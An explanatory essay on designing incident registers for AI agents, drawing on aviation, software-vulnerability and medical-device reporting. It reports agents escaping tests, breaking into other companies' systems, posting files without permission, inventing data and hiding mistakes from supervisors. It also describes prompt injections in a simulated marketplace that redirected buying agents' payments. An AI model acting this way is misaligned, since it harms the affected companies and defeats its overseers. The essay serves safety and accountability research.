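On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

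The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting scheme in 1975 and promised limited protection from punishment. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* recounts that pilots had misgivings about reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could ground them, so the FAA asked NASA to take over. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and NASA runs it. NASA says the staff are not allowed to have ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

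Each report form has a strip with the sender's name and contact details. An analyst first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. NASA forwards crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board, all with the names attached. For any other report, the analyst can contact the sender with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy, and staff delete anything else that could identify the people involved. They also remove company names, according to slides from NASA (2021). If the report points to a fixable hazard, NASA alerts the organisation responsible.

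The stamped strip is the pilot's proof of having reported. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what it is worth. The FAA may not use the report in enforcement, but it can still learn of the violation from someone else, such as a controller, and find that the pilot broke a rule. It will then impose no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
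- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes using the scheme. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out of controlled airspace, so he thought he had permission to enter. He flew through a corner of it without incident, but the same overlap of calls could have led to a collision on a busier day.

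Confidential reports are fairly cheap to process. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the US budget office, puts the annual processing cost at about $3 million for up to 126,000 ASRS reports, or about $24 per report. Reports about AI agents would probably cost more, because an agent's log can run to thousands of steps. NASA doesn't examine every report in depth. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, and FAA's *Business Rules* state that fewer than 20 per cent of reports enter the database.

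### Why the counts are not accident rates

ASRS can't give an accident rate, because it sends accident reports elsewhere. Its counts of lesser incidents are little more useful. According to FAA guidance, nobody verifies most reports, and even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. Some people have never heard of the scheme, and others report mainly to protect themselves. About 85 per cent of ASRS's reports come from airlines' internal reporting systems, so the total could jump when one more airline joins, without any change in safety.

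NASA tried to measure incident rates with a separate survey that asked a sample of pilots how many incidents they had seen. A 2009 review concluded that the results should not be used to measure rates or trends either, according to *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009).

NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS reports have prevented, so the system has to be judged by what people changed because of it. NASA says ASRS contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical stages of a flight.

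### A list that nearly lost its funding

Software security has a public register, the CVE list, which gives each known vulnerability an identifier. The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that let a malicious email leak private data, for example, is CVE-2025-32711. MITRE, a non-profit company, runs the list under contract with the US government. Anyone can request an identifier, and several hundred organisations can assign them. Many are software makers, so they often decide whether a complaint about their own product counts as a vulnerability. A researcher who disagrees can appeal within the programme. When an entry turns out to be wrong, the programme marks it "rejected" and never reuses the number, so old references to it still make sense.

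In April 2025, MITRE warned the board of the CVE programme, which lists known software flaws, that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract at the last moment for 11 months. By then some board members had announced a foundation to take over the list, and the following month the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database. The main risk was to new entries, because anyone can download the old ones. Without a coordinator, two successors could have given the same flaw different identifiers, and a company that followed only one of them might have missed a warning.

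The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes entries from the CVE list and adds a severity score, the type of weakness and the affected products. In February 2024 NIST cut back this work sharply, and thousands of entries went unanalysed. It hoped to clear the backlog by that September but did not, and in 2025 it said the backlog was still growing because submissions had risen by 32 per cent in 2024. Software that uses the NVD to match vulnerabilities to products can miss unanalysed entries. A custodian should therefore budget for analysing reports as well as collecting them, and show readers which entries are still waiting.

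### Mandatory reports about medical devices

Unlike pilots, makers of medical devices in the United States must report safety problems. They generally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes these reports, without patients' names, in a database called MAUDE.

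The reporting duty has not made the database complete. The FDA warns that the database alone can't show how often a device fails or how devices compare, because reports can be missing, late, inaccurate or unverified, and the database doesn't record how many people use each device. A report also doesn't establish that the device caused the injury. A manufacturer's deadline starts only once it recognises a possible link, and a surgeon may blame a bad result on the patient's illness.

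For years the FDA also let some manufacturers report familiar problems in summaries that did not appear in MAUDE. A surgeon who searched MAUDE for a device could find few reports and conclude that it was safe. After press coverage in 2019, the FDA ended the arrangement and released millions of these records. It had a defensible reason for the summaries, which saved staff from reading the same complaint thousands of times, but it could have shown the totals on the device's public page.

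| | ASRS | CVE list | NVD | MAUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian | NASA | MITRE | NIST | FDA |
| Who pays | FAA | CISA | US government | FDA |
| Who may submit | Anyone involved in aviation, or any other person | Anyone may request an entry | Nobody directly; entries come from the CVE list | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must; others may |
| What is public | A selection of reports, without names of people or companies | Published entries | Entries with NIST's analysis | Most reports, with product names |
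| Correcting errors | Analysts can question the sender only until they return the name strip | Entries marked "disputed" or "rejected" | NIST revises its analysis | Manufacturers file follow-up reports |
| If support ends | The FAA has a copy of the database, but confidential reporting stops | Copies survive, but new identifiers lack a coordinator | New entries appear without analysis | The legal duty remains, but someone must process and publish the reports |

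### A draft modelled on aviation

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published its proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026. The proposal followed incidents in which AI agents escaped security tests and broke into other companies' systems. An Nvidia executive told Axios (*Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*) that SAFE was modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and compared the harness, which can monitor everything an agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

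Members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report some near misses. A company could not excuse itself by saying its agent believed it was in a simulation. Members would keep the evidence, including prompts, tool calls and the agent's permissions.

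Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe these deadlines:

| Deadline | Step | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warn affected organisations | Those organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | Those customers |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first report | SAFE, in confidence |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate | The public |
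| 90 days | Give an update on repairs | Not specified in either account |

The public stage is the weakest because the 30-day report is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", and almost any company's lawyers could find a legal constraint. Accascina argues that the company involved should be able to correct errors and point out dangers, but should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

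SAFE would review everything around a failure, from the model and its tools to the people supervising it, and base its recommendations on weaknesses that recur across incidents. Suppose three developers report that their agents paid a fraudster after an email gave new bank details for a supplier. The models and products differ, but in each case nobody confirmed the change by phone. SAFE could recommend such a call and publish a test in which an agent receives a fake change of details. A buyer could use the test to check whether an agent's developer has followed the recommendation. The Linux Foundation says SAFE might publish reusable tests, detection rules and reference settings alongside its advice.

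The proposal calls for independent governance in which no single vendor controls the findings. Governments could join as "non-controlling observers". Accascina objects that SAFE has no counterpart to NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in the reports, and that the founding companies will have decided what counts as an incident before others can contribute. He wants public institutions such as the OECD to help define the categories and distribute the lessons, but not to have access to confidential reports.

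SAFE also lacks the FAA's promise. Axios found no formal safe harbour in the draft, so companies that report damaging facts about themselves would get no legal protection. An Nvidia security executive said there had been "very little pushback", because security teams are used to sharing information about threats. But a threat usually comes from an outsider, whereas a SAFE report may describe the company's own negligence. Even if a private exchange promises not to publish a report, a court could order its release. NASA largely avoids this problem by not keeping the sender's name. SAFE could delete names from its own copies, but it would also tell members to preserve detailed evidence, which injured customers could seek in a lawsuit.

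SAFE also differs from ASRS, its model, in who does the reporting. According to NASA's filing, ASRS reports come from individuals, not businesses, so a pilot doesn't need the airline's approval. SAFE puts the duty to report on member organisations, so an engineer who sees an agent leak data may first have to persuade a manager and the legal department. SAFE would be closer to ASRS if it also took reports directly from employees and hid their names from their employers.

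Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the Open Secure AI Alliance when it proposed SAFE. Both already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members are Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the six signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but gives no examples that a buyer could check. In early September 2026, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so companies had no working exchange to report to.

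### When the developer keeps the register

A developer can also publish its own incidents. In September 2026 OpenAI released a framework for reporting misalignment, together with six cases from the previous six months. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company's agents had invented data, put files on the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people supervising them. All six cases involved systems still under development, so outsiders could hardly have discovered them.

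However, OpenAI can only publish the incidents it knows about. Wheatley also reports that OpenAI did not know its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, until Hugging Face told the company.

### What the law requires

Companies can decline to join SAFE, but some already have legal duties to report. These duties cover far fewer events than SAFE would, because the laws mostly set the reporting threshold at serious harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both near misses and events that caused harm as incidents, and notes that there was no agreed definition of an incident as of July 2025.

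**California's SB 53** has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents, so buyers won't learn from it which developers had them.

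**New York's RAISE Act**, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which was amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers and publish annual reports.

Since August 2025, **the EU AI Act** has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, must report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days, or within ten after a death and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Most rules on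 high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The dates in the final text may differ.

The Act also provides for an EU database of high-risk systems. Providers must register who they are, what the system is for, and whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled. Most of this will be public, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and operators of critical infrastructure register nationally. The database doesn't list incidents, so a system could have caused several without its entry showing them. The invoice agent from the earlier example probably wouldn't appear, since paying suppliers isn't among the high-risk uses. A misdirected payment probably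 wouldn't meet California's reporting threshold either.

The United States has no national register of AI incidents. The Future Society, a non-profit, has proposed one with mandatory reports of deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and similar events, and voluntary reports of near misses. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said that sweeping requirements would burden developers and collect information of little use, and that reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that taking part could help a company in court, because it could show that it had learned from others' failures. That seems true if the company acted on those lessons, but its report of a weakness it never fixed would be evidence against it.

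### One register with two layers

The case for publication is strongest when someone has already suffered harm. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, told Bloomberg Government that when businesses hide a breach, the attackers still know about it and only the customers don't. The case is weaker for near misses, because publicity discourages developers from reporting them. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if voluntary sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Its members have an interest in limiting such duties, but pilots' distrust of the FAA's first scheme supports the argument.

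A custodian could divide the register into a public part for serious harm and a confidential part for near misses. The public part would name the agent, its version and its developer in each confirmed case. The confidential part would also hold logs and employees' reports. Separate staff would run it, and they would not be allowed to pass the logs or reports to anyone who grades or certifies developers. The custodian would publish recommendations drawn from either part.

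A rule like the FAA's, which protects a report but not the event it describes, could stop developers from hiding harm in the confidential layer. If a developer confidentially reported a serious loss and the customer also reported it, the custodian would publish the customer's account as if the developer had said nothing. The developer could still earn some credit for reporting promptly, as a pilot does, but only for inadvertent failures that it doesn't keep repeating.

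Removing names will protect AI developers less well than pilots, because only a few companies build the leading models. The custodian could wait to publish a lesson until two or three developers have reported the same weakness. But the custodian shouldn't wait if the weakness is dangerous, and it should tell developers this in advance.

Suppose that in March the invoice agent prepares a $40,000 payment to a fraudster and an employee stops it. The developer reports this in confidence. Two competitors send similar reports, and in April the custodian publicly recommends confirming new bank details by phone. In May the agent pays a fraudster $40,000 of another customer's money. The public page would name the agent and describe the loss, but it could not reveal that the developer had known of the weakness since March, which a buyer would want to know. The custodian can provide much of this information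 by showing, next to each recommendation, which developers have adopted it and when. Readers would then see that the developer had still not adopted the recommendation a month after it was published, and the March report would stay confidential.

Both layers need a plan for when funding runs out. The custodian should secure several years of funding in advance, let others keep complete copies of the public layer, and name a successor to continue its numbering. Copying the confidential layer would defeat its purpose. The founding agreement should say whether the confidential files go to the successor or are destroyed, because otherwise a bankrupt custodian's creditors might try to sell them.

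## Studies of who trusts such records

A public record of an AI agent's safety helps buyers only if they read it and judge it correctly. The reader could be a member of the public, a company choosing software, or another agent. Researchers have mostly studied the public, usually by showing people a certification label and asking how much they trust the AI.

### Labels shown to the public

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 adults representative of the Swiss population by age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations, and rated each from 0 to 100 for how much they would trust the AI. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label for digital services, and rated the same AI again as if it had the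 label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

The study had no comparison group, so some participants may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. While 81 per cent preferred an AI that had the label, only 55 per cent thought the label addressed their concerns. In 12 separate interviews, people pointed out that the label didn't cover how often an AI is right, and some thought this could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 said that "fair user interaction", one of the label's four categories, meant what they had expected.

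Newer experiments have comparison groups. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 128, 232 and 846 participants. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job at a company that screens applicants with a fictional AI system. The third used a representative UK sample and added low-stakes systems. People who saw a label rated the AI's competence and reliability at 5.1 out of 7 on average, against 4.3 for people who saw none, and their intention to use it at 4.0 against 3.4. The label worked about equally well for high and low stakes. In the second experiment, a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust more than one without the list, although people had no way to check that the system met them.

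The third experiment also looked at systems without a label, by having each participant rate two systems. When one had a label, people gave the other an average of 3.9 for competence and reliability, compared with 4.2 when neither had one. Participants read an explicit statement that the other system had not received a label. An online shop might leave this out, but a safety record with an empty certificate field would give much the same impression. A small developer that can't afford an audit could therefore lose customers when its rivals become certified, even if its agent is just as safe.

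Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system, but did raise it among people who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 520 people in Germany were asked to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest for them. One group had an AI adviser and was told nothing about its quality. A second group's AI adviser had a certificate from TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, and a third group's had a mathematical proof that it followed clients' preferences. A fourth group had a human adviser.

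People trusted the three AI advisers almost equally, at 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0 out of 5. They gave them about €52,000, €54,000 and €56,000 on average, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The proof made people more confident that they understood how the adviser worked, but it didn't make them trust the adviser more.

Differences in how the certification was described may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. Tausch and colleagues told people that the certificate did not guarantee that the adviser worked correctly. De Almeida and colleagues said that a panel of experts had checked the system, and gave no such warning. A certificate entry that lists its limits may therefore raise trust less than a vague label does, though that would be no reason to omit them.

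People's stated views of an AI can also change more than their behavior. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot. Explicit warnings made them trust it slightly less and say they were less likely to use it again, with each effect at most a fifth of a standard deviation. The warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced them.

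### More trust or more accurate trust

Most of the label experiments used imaginary systems, so the ratings could not be accurate or inaccurate. A label can raise trust without helping people tell good agents from bad ones. Suppose 100 people are considering a good agent and another 100 a bad one. Each user of the good agent gains $100, and each user of the bad one loses $200. Without a label, half of each group use the agent.

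| | Users of the good agent | Users of the bad agent | Share of all 200 who use an agent | Total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 50 | 50 | 50% | −$5,000 |
| Both agents have the label | 70 | 70 | 70% | −$7,000 |
| Only the good agent has it | 70 | 30 | 50% | +$1,000 |

Trust is accurate when people rely on good agents and avoid bad ones, so a study of a label has to include both kinds and record which ones people choose. Suppose people choose between one good agent and one bad one. If both have the label, a survey could show that it increased trust by 20 points even though people lose more money than before. If only the good agent has it, average trust could stay the same, and the label would appear to have failed if the study measured only that average.

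In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants worked through tasks such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews. In each round they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Every system had a score for accuracy and another for the quality of its data, which affected how well it would do on new cases. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only the accuracy score, and one group saw both.

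People who saw the accuracy score didn't hand over more decisions, but they chose better systems. The improvement was large enough to make up for a doubling in the number of poor systems, though it shrank when poor systems dominated the market. People who saw both scores also avoided the poor systems, but they were too cautious with the good ones. They handed over only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time, and ended up about 20 per cent worse off than if they had always delegated.

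This result is encouraging for safety records, because even incomplete information helped people choose. However, the scores in the experiment were true and measured something participants cared about directly. A buyer who sees "94 per cent on a safety benchmark" has to work out whether the score is genuine and what it means for an agent that will pay invoices.

OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarizes a study in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people with a certified system trusted it more than people with an uncertified one (3.5 against 3.2) and were less vigilant. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and a certified system that performed badly disappointed them more than an uncertified one. When the system was unreliable, the certificate made people more likely to follow its correct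 advice. They also need to reject its wrong advice, but OwnYourAI reports no result for that.

People in this study corrected their trust through experience because they could see the system fail. Experience would help less with the invoice agent that misdirects one payment in a thousand. Most of its customers would see nothing wrong for months, and during that time a certificate could make them check its payments less carefully.

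### Whom people would trust to test AI

Surveys in the United States find strong support for independent testing of AI. Gallup reports that 72 per cent of Americans want independent experts to conduct safety tests. Verasight reports that 89 per cent want third parties to review the most powerful systems, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine the development of very advanced AI, respondents ranked scientific organisations and national regulators above the companies developing it.

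How much people say they trust companies depends on how the question is worded. Fathom (2025) found that 56 per cent of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50 per cent trusted technology companies and 35 per cent trusted the federal government. But Futurum's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that only 15 per cent of the nearly 52,000 Americans in an Anthropic survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about developing and using AI. People may trust a "technology company" more than an "AI company", and "governing" AI may sound less self-interested than making decisions about one's own product.

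"Independent experts" is also an easy answer because it doesn't name an organisation. Support splits when people have to choose a particular kind of body. Just Capital found no consensus on who should monitor AI safety. Eighteen per cent of respondents chose an industry coalition, as did 29 per cent of those who use AI daily, and a fifth of all respondents weren't sure. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more on AI safety, 38 per cent of Republicans chose the government and 9 per cent chose Anthropic, so about half gave some other answer.

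A government custodian would start with more trust in some places than in others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that people in Southeast Asia are the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, while people in North America and Europe are more sceptical. TechRound reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute found 89 per cent support in the UK for an independent regulator with enforcement powers, but that 84 per cent feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. Trust can also change with politics. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the US government's ability to regulate AI.

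Who issues a label probably matters in practice as well as in surveys. In an experiment with 180 people, *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures* found that whether applicants thought an AI-run job interview was fair depended heavily on how much they trusted the label. This fits what Wischnewski and colleagues found about seals. None of the surveys shows whether people would look up an agent in a record before using it, which takes much more effort than answering a survey question.

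### Organisations that buy agents

There is little evidence on whether organisations read audit reports, benchmark scores or certificates before they buy an agent. Most of the available figures come from companies with a commercial interest, and they measure related things rather than whether buyers read these records.

One such figure is the share of AI suppliers with security certificates. Vertice's *Supplier compliance rates* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 this share fell from 62 to 46 per cent for ISO 27001, a security management standard, and from 61 to 45 per cent for SOC 2. Vertice, which works in software purchasing, attributes the fall to new suppliers that haven't yet set up compliance programmes. Many organisations are therefore buying AI from suppliers without these certificates. The figures don't show whether these buyers asked for a certificate and accepted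 the supplier's excuse, or never asked. They also don't show whether anyone reads the report when a supplier has one.

Buyers seem to find suppliers hard to judge even in cybersecurity, an older market than AI agents. Only 5 per cent of 5,000 IT leaders in 17 countries said that they and their organisation fully trusted their cybersecurity suppliers, according to a survey by Sophos, itself a cybersecurity supplier (*The Cybersecurity Trust Reality in 2026*, 2026). A buyer with so little trust might study every audit report or decide that they aren't worth reading.

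An AI may now read a report before any person does. G2's *AI Leads Initial Vendor Discovery* (2026) surveyed 335 business professionals, of whom 52 per cent used AI first to find and shortlist suppliers, and 72 per cent used it to sort suppliers' material before deciding what to examine more closely. If an auditor mentions on page 40 that the audit left out payments above $10,000, the buyer may learn this only if the AI's summary includes it. A custodian can make the summary more likely to include exclusions and failures by putting them in separate fields instead of leaving them in a long document.

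A fairly inexpensive experiment could fill much of this gap. Researchers could give purchasing staff two audit reports with the same verdict, one of which excludes the function the staff need, and count how many notice. They could then repeat the test with the staff's AI tools. A custodian could also count how many visitors open the full report behind a certificate, although this would not show whether they understood it.

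### Agents that choose other agents

An agent can read every entry in a record in seconds, but it may give too much weight to the wrong ones. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulates a market to study how agents buy. Each customer has an agent that looks for a restaurant meal or a building contractor. It searches a list of businesses, messages the businesses' own agents, compares offers and pays. The customer benefits only if the purchase includes everything they asked for, and benefits more if the price is low.

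To test manipulation, the researchers changed businesses' descriptions of themselves. Some restaurants claimed false credentials, such as a mention in the Michelin guide. Others used false social proof, claiming 50,000 satisfied customers and a rating as the best in the city. A third group warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The last two versions contained prompt injections that told the customer's agent to choose the restaurant or avoid its rivals.

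The models differed widely:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics.
- GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the false credentials and social proof, though the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini.
- GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable. Prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. False credentials and social proof also won extra payments, especially from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

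Developers have since released much stronger models, so this ranking is a poor guide to the agents on sale now. The differences still matter for a safety record, because its readers will include cheap and outdated agents as well as the best ones.

Accurate trust requires accepting genuine credentials as well as resisting false ones. An agent that ignores every credential would have done perfectly in this test, but it would be no better at finding a safe supplier. To distinguish that agent from one that can recognize genuine credentials, researchers would have to give some businesses genuine certificates that the agent could check and others forged ones, then see whether the agent chose the businesses with genuine certificates more often. Bansal and colleagues tested only what sellers wrote in their own descriptions, about themselves or their rivals. Their market had no separate record of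 ratings, though they designed it so that others could add one.

A false record can mislead even an agent that reads it correctly, as Silverfort's fake downloads on ClawHub did.

The order in which offers arrive could also make the record irrelevant. When three businesses made offers, every model strongly favoured the first. GPT-4.1 did best, but when hiring contractors it still accepted the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer, so even Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to fool with false credentials, sometimes didn't compare offers at all. An agent that pays the first bidder gains nothing from a safety record unless it has to check the record before it can pay.

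Longer lists didn't help either. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. A record would probably serve such agents better if it first removed candidates that fail a buyer's fixed requirements, such as a current certificate covering payments, and then returned a short list.

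Agents that read user reports risk prompt injection, because anyone who can file a report can hide instructions for the agent in it. The custodian could keep the free text separate from the checked fields, and buyers could set their agents to base decisions only on those fields.

### A decentralised record or a known custodian

The main argument for a decentralised record is that no single party can suppress an entry. The surveys suggest that people would value this. Few people trust AI companies to make decisions about AI, and most people in the UK expect their government to favour large technology companies. If an AI company or the government ran the record alone, readers could reasonably suspect it of leaving out embarrassing reports.

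But the label experiments suggest that people trust a certificate partly because they trust its issuer, and a decentralised record may have no issuer they recognise. It may also be less independent than it appears if a few reviewers write most of the entries, as happened on ERC-8004. A decentralised record also doesn't give anyone the access they need to check a developer's claims. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) notes that companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security to justify restricting outsiders' access to their systems. Preventing people from suppressing entries doesn't make the entries accurate, and people in Erlei and colleagues' experiment chose better because the scores were true.

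When a record has a known custodian, someone is responsible for its errors. A developer with a false report on its page knows whom to contact, and so does a buyer who relied on a forged certificate. This fits the public's preference for independent experts. It also fits interviews by Scharowski and colleagues, in which people wanted to know who created the label and who monitored it, and said that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they audit.

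A trusted name can raise confidence in every entry, including the bad ones (second row of the table above). TRUSTe's seal may have raised confidence in untrustworthy websites in this way. A trusted custodian therefore has to be stricter about what it admits, because its mistakes will persuade more readers. A government agency acting as custodian may also lose half the public's trust after an election, even if the quality of its work hasn't changed.

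Whether a record has one custodian or many matters less for agents than it seems. An agent doesn't need a single custodian for convenience, because software can check signatures from a dozen sources as easily as from one. But someone still has to decide which signatures the agent accepts, and most buyers will probably leave that to the agent's developer. A few large developers could then become the custodians of a decentralised record in practice, although nobody chose them and they may not accept responsibility for errors.

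None of these experiments compared the two arrangements directly. A fair test would show buyers and their agents the same entries, some of them false, and tell half of them that a named custodian keeps the record and the other half that it is decentralised. Researchers could then let the custodian correct some errors and suppress some true reports, and count how often each group chose a safe agent.
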